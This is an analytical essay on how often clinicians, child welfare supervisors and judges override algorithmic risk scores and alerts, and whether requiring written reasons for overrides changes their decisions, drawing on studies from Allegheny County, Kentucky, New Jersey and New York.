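High override rates make alerts look less useful than they are. Most of the reasons doctors gave for overriding the kidney alert were sensible reasons to wait. They wanted to repeat the blood pressure reading, look through the chart or talk to the patient, none of which they could do in the first seconds of a visit.

Some later followed the advice. Doctors overrode the alert most of the time, but it still changed their treatment. Across the trial, 49.9 percent of patients whose doctors saw the alert received treatment in line with its recommendations, compared with 34.6 percent of patients whose doctors did not. Blood pressure also fell significantly more in the first group.

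Hussain and colleagues found the same problem in how researchers measure acceptance. Some count clicks on the alert's own buttons, while others search the patient's chart for later changes, such as a lower dose the next day. In three studies that used both methods on the same alerts, chart searches gave higher acceptance rates than click counts: 41 percent versus 26, 66 versus 40, and 47 versus 18.

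This complicates the third view. An override rate of 90 percent with or without a required reason doesn't prove that the reason had no effect, because a doctor who has just promised to monitor a patient may be more likely to do it. Without the promise, the share of doctors who could be shown to have followed through might have been lower than 36 percent. The kidney trial can't settle this, since it compared an alert that required reasons with no visible alert. The Philadelphia painkiller trial compared the two versions directly, but it measured only whether doctors reordered the drug.

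A hotline supervisor has less room for this kind of delayed agreement, because screening out a referral usually closes it.

### From fixed rules to risk scores

All of these trials tested alerts based on fixed rules. A warfarin rule applies if the patient is taking warfarin, and the kidney alert used laboratory results and a blood pressure limit. A predictive score like Allegheny's has no single trigger of this kind.

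When a rule triggers a drug warning, the doctor can see why and answer it directly, for example by writing that the patient has taken both drugs for years. A supervisor who sees a high-risk flag doesn't know which facts produced it, so an answer is harder to write. This larger burden might stop more overrides than the menu on a drug alert does.

Doctors are also often nearly certain that a drug warning doesn't apply, because they have seen the same harmless warning many times. Nobody can be that sure a child will be safe for the next two years, so more supervisors than doctors should be unsure enough for a small burden to lead them to accept the recommendation. Supervisors also face far fewer flags, so they have more time to think about each explanation.

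These differences suggest that hospital trials understate how much requiring a reason can change decisions elsewhere. But supervisors can develop stock phrases as easily as doctors can. "The score does not reflect the family's current situation" would fit almost any override of a risk score, just as "will monitor" fits almost any override of a drug alert.

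## How the override process works in Allegheny County's child welfare hotline

Supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline have had to record their reasons for some overrides since 2016. The county says they still override regularly. However, the published override rates differ by a factor of two, and the override rules have changed several times.

### From the call to the decision

A referral begins when someone such as a teacher or relative phones the hotline. Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate every report of child abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool's recommendation matters only for these discretionary referrals, which made up 79 percent of all referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

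The call screener checks the caller's account, works out who belongs to the household and looks everyone up in the county's records. These steps can determine the tool's recommendation. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a mother with no history at the agency. When staff added the father to the referral, the tool recommended an investigation. The screener attributed this to the father having children with other people who had long histories there.

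The screener also picks the type of allegation from a list, and the model has used that choice since late 2018. One staff member tried not "to go super crazy on allegations" when that might raise the score unfairly. A screener who does this may keep a referral below the cut-off, leaving the supervisor no default to override. The hotline's override count therefore probably misses some disagreement with the tool.

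Accounts differ on whether screeners make their recommendation before running the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report that they do. Kawakami and colleagues, an overlapping team, describe screeners using the score to make the recommendation. The supervisor gets two fairly independent opinions if screeners recommend first, but a recommendation made using the score may partly repeat the tool's.

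Screeners have also rated referrals themselves, on scales of 1 to 3, for risk and for the severity of any threat to the child's safety. In a 2018 study, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues multiplied the two ratings and found that screeners' decisions followed the product more closely than they followed the tool's score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

In about one in ten discretionary referrals during the tool's first years, someone visited the home before the hotline decided whether to open a formal investigation. These visits usually happened because the household included a child under four.

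The supervisor reads the screener's report and the score, asks for more information if necessary, and decides. A screener who disagrees with a default can recommend against it, but only the supervisor can override it.

### The defaults and the form

The first version of the tool calculated two scores for each child. One predicted whether someone would report the child again if the hotline closed the referral, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care if the hotline investigated. Staff saw the highest score for any child on the referral. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", but a high re-referral score did not, so a referral could show a 20 without defaulting to an investigation.

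Despite its name, the mandatory screen-in was only a default. Supervisors could close the referral if they documented their reasons.

On November 29, 2018, the county introduced a new model that predicted only foster care placement. It also introduced the "High Risk Protocol" notice and a "Low Risk Protocol", under which the software pre-selects the option to close the referral. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives the history of the rules.

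| From | Default is to investigate | Default is not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Foster care score of 18 or more | No such default |
| November 2018 | Score of 18 or more and a child of 16 or under | Score of 10 or less and every child 12 or older |
| October 2019 | Same as above | Score of 12 or less and every child 7 or older |

The rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024 match the last row, except that the high-risk default required a child under 16. Referrals that meet neither set of conditions have no default, such as a family with a score of 19 whose only child is 17, or a family with a score of 5 and a toddler. The county has revised the rules often, so the 2024 version may not be current.

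Supervisors can override either default, but they appear to need a written reason only when they decide not to investigate a high-risk referral. Neither Kawakami and colleagues nor the county's 2024 account mentions one for investigating a low-risk referral.

### How often supervisors override the high-risk default

The county reported that the hotline screened in 61 percent of the referrals marked for automatic screening in, which gives the 39 percent override rate mentioned earlier. Chouldechova's study found an override rate of about a quarter. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21 percent of children with a mandatory screen-in.

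| Source | Period | What it counts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | Children, excluding families with open cases | 21% |
| Chouldechova's study, cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services | Not given | Mandatory screen-in decisions | About 25% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | Referrals | 39% |
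| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | October 2019 to October 2020 | Children, once for each cluster of referrals | 18% |

The difference between counting children and counting referrals explains only part of the gap between 21 and 39 percent. Every child on a referral gets the same decision, so the override rate will be lower per child than per referral if supervisors override more often for small families. Cheng and colleagues' data contain about two children per referral. Suppose that 50 flagged referrals involve one child each, another 50 involve three each, and supervisors override 39 in total. To bring the rate per child down to about 21 percent, they would have to override 37 of the one-child referrals and only two of the three-child referrals. Supervisors may be more cautious about large families, but the difference is probably not that big.

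The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap either. The county's period runs about six months past the end of Cheng and colleagues' data. If supervisors had overridden 21 percent of flagged referrals until then, they would have had to override nearly nine in ten in the remaining months to reach 39 percent overall. The rate was also already 37 percent in the tool's first full year.

Families who already had an open case may account for more of the difference. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because the hotline handled their referrals automatically, but the county's figure may include them. The hotline typically closed these referrals until September 2017, then began giving them a reduced form of investigation. From July 2019, most got a full investigation.

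Suppose these families accounted for 15 percent of flagged referrals, which is about their share of all children in the later data. If the county counted both the closures and the reduced investigations as disagreement with the tool, supervisors overrode about 28 percent of the remaining flagged referrals, close to Chouldechova's figure. But if it counted the reduced investigations as agreement, excluding these families hardly changes the 39 percent.

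Cheng and colleagues also used corrected scores, whereas the fault made the tool display some wrong ones until December 2017. When the tool wrongly flagged a referral and the supervisor closed it, the hotline presumably recorded an override that Cheng and colleagues would not have counted. This would make the county's rate higher than theirs, by an unknown amount.

These differences in method could explain the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The 39 percent figure is probably the better measure of how often the hotline closed a referral despite the on-screen flag. The 21 percent figure is probably better for measuring how often supervisors with a real choice rejected an accurate score. Neither figure suggests that supervisors treated the default as mandatory.

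### Later figures

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the hotline screened in 82 percent of 5,113 high-risk entries in 2019 and 2020. Supervisors therefore apparently overrode the default to screen in for the other 18 percent. The hotline also screened in 19 percent of 1,741 low-risk entries, against the default to screen out. An entry is one child in one "episode", meaning a referral or a cluster of referrals within 14 days of each other. An episode counted as screened in if the hotline investigated any referral in it, so the figures could miss a few high-risk overrides.

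Cheng and colleagues' 21 percent is a better baseline than 39 percent for the later figure of 18 percent, because both count children. Even the fall from 21 to 18 percent exaggerates the change, since the later data include families with open cases, and by then the hotline was investigating most of their referrals as a matter of policy. If these families made up 15 percent of the high-risk entries and the hotline investigated all of them, supervisors overrode the default for about 21 percent of the rest, the same rate as before.

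Staff may be right that they disagree with the tool less than they used to, but the published rates are too inconsistent to confirm it.

### What staff said about overriding

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021 and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six and a half minutes. At that pace, an explanation that took five minutes to write would nearly double the time per decision. This helps explain why staff found the text box tedious, even though only a minority of referrals required it.

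The explanation is also hard to write well. The county told staff little about how the model worked because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So a supervisor had to argue against a score without knowing what had raised it. Staff guessed, or ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

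The monthly meetings about overrides added to the pressure. One staff member, apparently a supervisor, described referrals in which the allegation was minor but the family's history had produced a high-risk notice. When a screener asked whether such a referral really had to go to an investigator, the staff member would talk it through with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". In cases like this, some staff went along with the tool against their own judgment.

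Staff who reported scores that looked wrong often got no reply. Those who got replies sometimes found them dismissive or even hostile, and one staff member said the replies mostly explained "why the score is actually right". Some stopped giving feedback.

The replies may often have been correct, since a surprising score can still be accurate. But if supervisors expect to be told that the tool is right, they have little reason to write a careful objection. They will either accept the recommendation or write just enough to complete the override.

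### The county's reply

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in its 2024 summary that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The summary also says that supervisors override the defaults "regularly", and concludes that the county has introduced the tool prudently, without overriding human participation. The department planned to train new staff on how the tool works.

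The override rates support the county on one point, which is that supervisors do not approve everything the tool recommends. They reject at least a fifth of high-risk defaults, whereas clerks in the Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

However, supervisors can override regularly and still accept some recommendations they think are wrong. Suppose they disagree with 30 of 100 high-risk flags, but the burden leads them to override only 20. The override rate is 20 percent, even though the burden has stopped a third of the overrides they wanted to make. The county's reply would be true whether or not the burden had stopped any overrides.

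### What 13 interviews can show

The interviews are good evidence of the pressure and how it worked. Staff independently connected it to the form, the meetings and the lack of useful replies, and they had no obvious reason to invent stories about ignoring their own judgment.

The interviews are poor evidence of how often this happened. Only supervisors can override a default, and the study included four of them. Kawakami and colleagues removed the speakers' identifiers from some sensitive quotations to protect staff, so readers can't tell whether two complaints came from the same person. Staff may also remember frustrating referrals better than routine ones.

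The interviews don't establish how often supervisors gave in to the tool against their own judgment, which greatly affects how many families are investigated for that reason. In the tool's first years, the hotline handled about 1,000 discretionary referrals a month. If the tool flagged a quarter of them as high risk, it would flag about eight a day. If supervisors gave in on one in ten of those, the hotline would investigate about 300 families a year as a result. If each of the four supervisors gave in three times a year, it would investigate 12.

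Kawakami and colleagues watched supervisors make 14 decisions, of which only three or four would normally involve a high-risk flag. That is too few to settle the question. A better measure would require supervisors to record what they would do before seeing the tool's recommendation.

### Douglas County, where teams decided first

Douglas County, Colorado, used a similar process, in which small teams of caseworkers met to discuss each report of possible maltreatment and decide whether to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20 and others to work without it. Teams with the score looked at it only after they had reviewed the report and the family's history and reached an initial view.

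*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. When the score matched a team's view, the caseworkers noted it and moved on. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number".

When the score contradicted a team's view, the team usually explained it away. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another closed a neglect report with the same score because it had heard nothing to suggest the child was malnourished. Teams said the model put too much weight on history or couldn't account for the family's current circumstances.

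High scores changed only two decisions. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because nobody could rule out that a child's cuts came from abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the caseworkers contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

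Two out of 207 understates the score's influence, because only some of the teams saw the score and it often didn't conflict with their first view. If teams saw the score for half of the reports, and it conflicted with their first view in a fifth of those, they changed their minds in about two of 20 conflicts, which is still a small share but is 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate. Their estimate is imprecise, though, so the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

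Caseworkers apparently needed no paperwork to disagree with the score. The county told them that scores did not mandate any action, and Eiermann and colleagues describe no default, form or special approval for going against one. A supervisor could review the decision afterwards, however, and one team worried that the supervisor might overturn its choice to close a report "because of the score".

The transcripts are also relevant to whether giving reasons makes people reconsider their decisions. These caseworkers explained their disagreement without being required to, and they generally used their reasons to defend the decision they had already made. But they were talking to colleagues who mostly shared their view. A supervisor who has to write for an analytics team may be more self-critical, or may only word the reasons more carefully.

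### A western county with a score only in the morning

A second comparison comes from a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Teams of up to three caseworkers and a facilitator met in the morning and the afternoon to review referrals. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score only in the morning.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to estimate how access to the score affected decisions, with about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Vaithianathan also helped develop Allegheny's tool. They found that access made teams slightly less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, and more likely to put the families they did investigate on a less intrusive track. Access had no clear effect on higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded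 over time.

The county encouraged facilitators to look at the score but didn't require it, and told the teams to deliberate as they had before. So teams probably didn't have to justify disagreeing with the score. Facilitators consulted it for at most three-quarters of the children whose referrals came up in the morning.

Morning and afternoon teams were not perfectly comparable. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. Haim and Vaithianathan did not have precise records of which earlier referrals went to morning teams, so they could not directly check whether this difference existed before the tool. They adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of referral, but a small effect is hard to separate from a difference that large. One sentence in the results section also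 describes an increase in low-risk investigations, although the abstract and the estimated effects indicate a decrease.

### The score or the burden?

Allegheny's tool seems to have changed decisions much more than either of the others, but mainly where it set a default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the hotline in 2019 and 2020 with the hotline before the tool was introduced, adjusting for differences in the families and referrals. The chance of an investigation rose from 56 to 77 percent for children in the high-risk group. For children just below that group, who had high scores but no default, the chance went from 53 to 52 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

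| | Allegheny County | Douglas County | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A supervisor | A team | A team |
| When they see the score | Before deciding | After an initial decision | During a morning meeting, if the facilitator opens it |
| Role of the score | Sets a default for the highest-risk and many low-risk referrals | Mandates no action | Additional information |
| Disagreeing with a high score | Written reason and monthly review of overrides | Discussion, with a possible second review | No justification apparent |
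| Effect on high-risk referrals | Investigations up 21 percentage points | Two decisions changed in the transcripts | No clear effect |

Allegheny's default, form and monitoring seem more likely than trust in the score to explain much of the rise in investigations of high-risk children. If staff had simply trusted the score, investigations should also have become more common for children just below the high-risk group, and the Colorado teams should have changed their minds more often.

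Under the low-risk default, the chance of an investigation fell from 33 to 26 percent. For other low scores, which had no default, it fell from 34 to 29 percent. The default therefore made little difference, and overriding it apparently requires no written reason. This may mean that a pre-selected answer has a limited effect unless rejecting it takes more work.

The difference between Allegheny's two defaults has another plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the paperwork. Child welfare staff tend to worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit, so they may follow a warning more readily than a reassurance. Eiermann and colleagues cite a randomized trial of the Douglas County tool that found a similar pattern. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

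The high-risk group also has the most alarming scores, and the label "High Risk Protocol" may frighten a supervisor more than a number would. The two periods that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared were three years apart. In that time the county changed how it handled families with open cases, and the pandemic began partway through the second period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for both, but warn that they can't cleanly separate the tool's effects from those of the policies around it.

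The comparison between the counties is also uncertain because they used the tool under different conditions. The Douglas County teams discussed each report and took a position before they saw the score, much like doctors who see a drug alert after choosing a drug. They were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. Allegheny's supervisors saw the score first, decided individually and had used the tool for years. Any of these differences could make Allegheny's supervisors more likely to follow the score, even without an override form.

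A score may also help without putting much pressure on staff to follow it. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomized trial in another child welfare agency, in a setting they consider similar to theirs, where introducing a risk score reduced children's injuries recorded by hospitals. If the teams there were equally free to ignore the score, it helped them without an override burden, perhaps by pointing them to facts they would otherwise have missed.

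## What happens when judges must explain departures from a risk score

Allegheny's child welfare agency counts its supervisors' overrides and discusses them every month. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may also see a risk score, and some states require the judge to explain certain departures from it. But judges have no manager watching their override rate, and they have more to fear from the public.

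### How a score becomes a recommendation

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. As Albright describes it, a court officer interviewed each defendant after booking and added up points for "yes" and "no" answers. Most questions were about the defendant's record, such as whether they had another case pending or had missed court before. Others covered the seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant had a verified local address and a means of support. More points meant a higher predicted risk of missing court or getting arrested again.

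The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points that determined it. The June 2011 law attached a recommendation to the two lower levels.

| Points | Level | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Low | Release without money bail |
| 6 to 13 | Moderate | Release without money bail |
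| 14 to 24 | High | None |

The points are a prediction, but the recommendations in the last column are a policy choice. Before the law changed, judges granted release without money bail in 32 percent of cases. The new law recommended it for the 90 percent rated low or moderate. Albright calculates that the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing. A Kentucky judge could therefore believe every score and still disagree with about two-thirds of the recommendations.

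### What the laws require

*Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, is the main bail provision of the 2011 reform. If a defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial and is unlikely to endanger others, the court "shall order the defendant released" without requiring money up front. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same release, but the court must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

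The reform required judges to consider the risk assessment, but in 2011 this section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes didn't mention it. A judge who thought a defendant rated "low" would flee could read the section as leaving the question of flight risk to the judge. By 2025, the section explicitly required courts to consider the assessment, along with other factors.

The section does require written reasons for a separate decision, denying release through bail credit. Kentucky gives most defendants held on money bail a credit of $100 for each day they spend in jail, and releases them once the credit covers the bail. A court can refuse this to someone it finds to be a flight risk or a danger, but it must then "document the reasons for denying the release in a written order".

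Suppose a judge ignores the recommendation and sets bail of $2,000 for a low-risk defendant. Under this section the judge writes nothing, and the defendant earns release after 20 days. The judge has to write an order only to block the credit, whether the defendant is rated low or high risk. A judge could avoid writing the order by setting bail at $50,000, which takes 500 days to work off.

In 2011, Kentucky added a second requirement for judges to give written reasons, this one for some drug cases. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), a court must release defendants without money bail if a conviction could lead to presumptive probation, unless it finds that they are a flight risk or a danger to themselves or others. A court that refuses release must give its reasons in a written order, whatever the defendant's risk score.

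Both of Kentucky's written duties therefore depend on the outcome, not on whether the judge disagrees with the tool. Departing from the recommendation required only the spoken reason that Albright describes, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Under the New Jersey Statutes (2014), a court that makes a release order "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must "provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". The clause requires no explanation for following the recommendation, so the burden is one-sided. It applies to departures in both directions, such as adding a condition that the assessment didn't recommend or dropping one that it did.

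But the explanation goes in a release document, and a defendant who stays in jail doesn't have one. The clause therefore seems to require an explanation from a judge who releases someone against the assessment's recommendation, but not from a judge who jails someone despite a recommendation to release. Detention has its own procedure, which starts with a motion from the prosecutor. In an early case under the new law, the New Jersey Appellate Division heard the state's appeal after a judge denied such a motion.

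| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the judge must give | Does it depend on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, release of low- and moderate-risk defendants | Requiring money bail anyway | A few spoken words, in practice | Yes |
| Kentucky, jail credit | Refusing release through the credit | A written order | No |
| Kentucky, some drug cases | Refusing release | A written order | No |
| New Jersey | Releasing someone on terms that depart from the recommendation | An explanation in the release document | Yes |

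### Kentucky's release rates

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarise Megan Stevenson's comparison of release rates in Kentucky before and after the 2011 reform. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

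The median Kentucky judge followed the recommendation to release defendants without money bail for only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges followed it in more than 70 percent of cases and others almost never did. *Judging Risk*, a law review article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, cites a federal court's finding of a similarly high override rate in Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

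Albright's results seem to point the other way. In about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a baseline of 31 percent.

A second comparison used defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Before the reform, the lower group was already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Judges heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the higher group, and the higher group was more likely to have a felony conviction. After the reform, the gap was 12.7 points. The other differences between the groups had stayed about the same, so Albright attributes the extra 6.2 points to the recommendation.

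That estimate could be slightly too high, because some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made them mandatory. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80 percent of cases, which lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, so relative to that rate, the effect is the 30 to 40 percent increase mentioned earlier.

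The most revealing result is for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, though judges hardly needed a rating to see that they were low-risk. The judges probably learned little from the rating, which fits Albright's argument that a recommendation makes a lenient decision that goes wrong less damaging to the judge. Albright cites reporting that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

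Albright also cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from removing the recommendation.

The two Kentucky studies conflict less than they appear to, because Albright counts what judges ordered and Stevenson counts who got out. Before the reform, 63 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out, but judges granted only about a third of these defendants release without money bail, so roughly half of those released must have posted money bail. If judges mostly dropped money bail for defendants who would have posted it anyway, their orders would change much more than the release rate.

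The reform also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. The people who still reached jail probably faced more serious charges on average, which could have hidden some of the increase in releases. Albright left out the offences affected by this change.

Neither study isolates the effect of having to give a reason. The requirement to give a spoken reason was introduced together with the recommendation, so Albright's estimate includes the effects of both, though the recommendation probably accounts for nearly all of it. Judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of cases.

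### New York City, 2021 to 2023

New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether people will return to court, because state law doesn't let judges set bail on the grounds that a defendant seems dangerous. Scores run from 0 to 25, and people with higher scores are expected to be more likely to return. The tool recommends release on recognizance (without bail or supervision) for scores of 19 or above. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation can depend on the charge.

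In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 arraignments, the court appearances where judges decide on pretrial release. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies and 77 percent of those charged with nonviolent felonies. Judges followed that recommendation in 30 percent of the violent cases and 51 percent of the nonviolent ones. The table gives judges' override rates in both directions, excluding the few cases in which the tool recommended considering all options.

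| Most serious charge | Overrides of a recommendation to release | Overrides of a recommendation against release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 17% | 25% |

In violent cases, judges were far more willing to override the tool to be stricter than to be more lenient. For misdemeanors, where a mistaken release is less likely to make the news, the pattern reversed.

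The 70 percent includes supervised release. When the tool recommended release in a violent case, judges chose supervised release 29 percent of the time and bail or jail 41 percent of the time. Some of the difference between the columns arises because a judge can follow a recommendation against release by choosing supervision, bail or jail, but can follow a recommendation to release in only one way.

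Goh and colleagues can't tell whether judges looked at the recommendation. A judge who never opened the assessment and set bail out of habit would count as having overridden the recommendation. Prosecutors' bail requests may have mattered more than the recommendation did.

In violent felony cases, judges released on recognizance only 39 percent of people with a perfect score of 25, even though earlier research on the tool found that 96 percent of people with that score attended every court date. They followed 48 percent of release recommendations in assault cases but only 11 percent in firearm and weapons cases, although people facing felony weapons charges are more likely than others to return to court. Judges may have been considering danger, regardless of whether the law allows it. The law isn't perfectly clear on this, since a 2022 amendment requires judges to consider any history of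 using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

Judges also followed release recommendations less often for people with past convictions or no current address, factors the score already takes into account. Allegheny's supporters had worried about this double counting. In violent cases, judges followed a release recommendation for 43 percent of White defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. The gap shrank from 17 to 9 percentage points after Goh and colleagues adjusted for other differences, including criminal record and housing.

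These figures don't show what happens when judges must explain departures. Goh and colleagues describe the factors that New York judges must weigh but mention no duty to give reasons for departing from the assessment, and their data don't include judges' explanations. The figures do show how much local practice can matter. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and only 39 to 43 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. These judges used the same tool under the same state law, so a statewide rule about reasons could not explain the gap.

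### Why judges may respond less than hotline staff

A judge's explanation goes into the case file rather than to an analytics team like Allegheny County's. A higher court may read it on appeal, but the appeal concerns that defendant, not how often the judge departs from the score. Judicial independence also makes it hard for anyone to use a monthly count of departures as the county does.

The explanation can also be nearly empty. "Flight risk" only restates the legal test for refusing release, and it fits almost any defendant, much as "will monitor" fits almost any drug alert. Some Kentucky legislators seem to have seen this problem. A later bill would have required judges who refused release in the drug cases to give reasons "specific to the defendant".

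Judges then have to consider what happens if they are wrong. Twenty-nine states, including Kentucky, elect their trial judges. Stevenson and Doleac describe a common belief that voters will punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. This belief is consistent with the earlier finding that judges seeking re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote.

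In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, a risk tool for sentencing did no better. The state adopted the tool in 2002 to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders diverted fell from 34 to 33 percent, and the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of those the tool recommended for diversion. Some judges may have lacked alternatives to jail, but diversion was also uncommon in many of the most populous counties.

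New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after its reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints judges there, and that both governors in those years supported the changes. This is consistent with judges responding to whoever controls their careers. The explanation clause was one small part of a comprehensive bail law, and no study has separated its effect from the rest, so it would be a mistake to credit the clause with the decline.

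However, the comparison with hotline staff is partly unfair to judges, because the direction of a recommendation may matter more than the profession of the person receiving it. Allegheny's high-risk default recommends the cautious choice, so a supervisor who accepts it avoids both the paperwork and the blame. Kentucky recommended release, the choice that judges fear. When New York's tool advised against release in violent cases, judges overrode it only 4 percent of the time, far less often than Allegheny's supervisors override a high-risk flag. Many of those judges would have refused release without any advice, but the figure is a reason to doubt that judges simply ignore algorithms.

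### Paperwork against blame

The earlier arithmetic also works for a judge who fears one mistake more than the other. Suppose the judge weighs the blame for a release that goes wrong at 100, a needless detention at 10, and the effort of writing an explanation at 5. With no duty to write, the judge detains anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10/110, or about 9 percent.

| Tool recommends | Decision that requires writing | Judge detains above this chance of misconduct |
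|---|---|---|
| Release | Detention | 14% |
| Detention | Release | 5% |

The duty to write an explanation counteracts the judge's fear when the tool recommends release, raising the threshold for detention from 9 to 14 percent. When the tool recommends detention, the duty adds to that fear and lowers the threshold to 5 percent. A judge who cared equally about both mistakes would have a threshold of 50 percent with no duty to explain. To raise the fearful judge's threshold to 50 percent when the tool recommends release, the burden of explaining would have to be 45, nine times the value assumed here.

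Reducing the blame moves the threshold more than requiring the form does. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad outcome, as Albright's argument allows, the threshold is 17 percent when no written explanation is required and 25 percent when one is.

Kentucky's requirements for written explanations apply only when a judge refuses release, so they always counteract the fear of a bad release. New Jersey's clause can add to that fear, because a judge who releases someone against the assessment's advice must explain the decision in the release document. If that person then commits a serious crime, reporters and political opponents can quote the signed explanation. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Albright notes that the backlash arose partly because the bail was inconsistent with the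 man's risk assessment.

The judge in the example would release nearly everyone with a perfect score in New York, because only 4 percent of them miss a court date. Real judges mostly don't release them in violent cases. Either real judges care even less about a needless detention than the example assumes, or they fear misconduct other than a missed court date. In the second case, an explanation about attendance doesn't address their concern.

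In Kentucky, judges had to write an order to refuse release in drug cases but not to require money bail in other low-risk cases. The drug law also gave defendants a stronger claim to release, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the written order. Isolating it would require adding or removing the order and changing nothing else, and no study of these reforms has done that.

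Kentucky later began automatically releasing people arrested for certain misdemeanors if they had low risk scores, without asking a judge to decide. Albright (2025) describes the program in a separate paper. Nobody had to override a recommendation or explain doing so, and if a release went wrong, no individual judge had signed it. People with more serious charges or higher scores still went before a judge, and in those cases judges have the most to fear from a release.

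## Whether the overrides that burdens prevent are errors or corrections

When a form leads a judge or supervisor to accept a recommendation they would otherwise have overridden, it prevents a mistake if the recommendation was right and a correction if it was wrong. Much of the dispute over one-sided burdens is about which of these happens more often. An agency can't find out by counting overrides or by checking what share of its overrides are right.

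### The overrides that disappear

At a hypothetical agency, staff make 100 overrides, of which 60 correct the algorithm's errors and 40 are mistakes. If the agency introduces a form and staff stop making 50 of these overrides, the form's effect depends on which 50 they drop.

| Overrides that staff drop | Corrections lost | Mistakes avoided | Change in correct decisions | Share of remaining overrides that are right |
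|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ones they are least sure of | 20 | 30 | 10 more | 80% |
| A random half, because they lack time | 30 | 20 | 10 fewer | 60% |

In both rows, 60 percent of all overrides were right before the form was introduced. The form's effect depends on what share of the overrides it prevents would have been right, rather than on this average. Economists would call the prevented overrides the marginal ones.

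A burden can also make an agency's decisions worse when most overrides are mistakes. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 overrides were right. If the form deters careful staff more than overconfident ones, the 50 lost overrides might include 30 corrections and only 20 errors.

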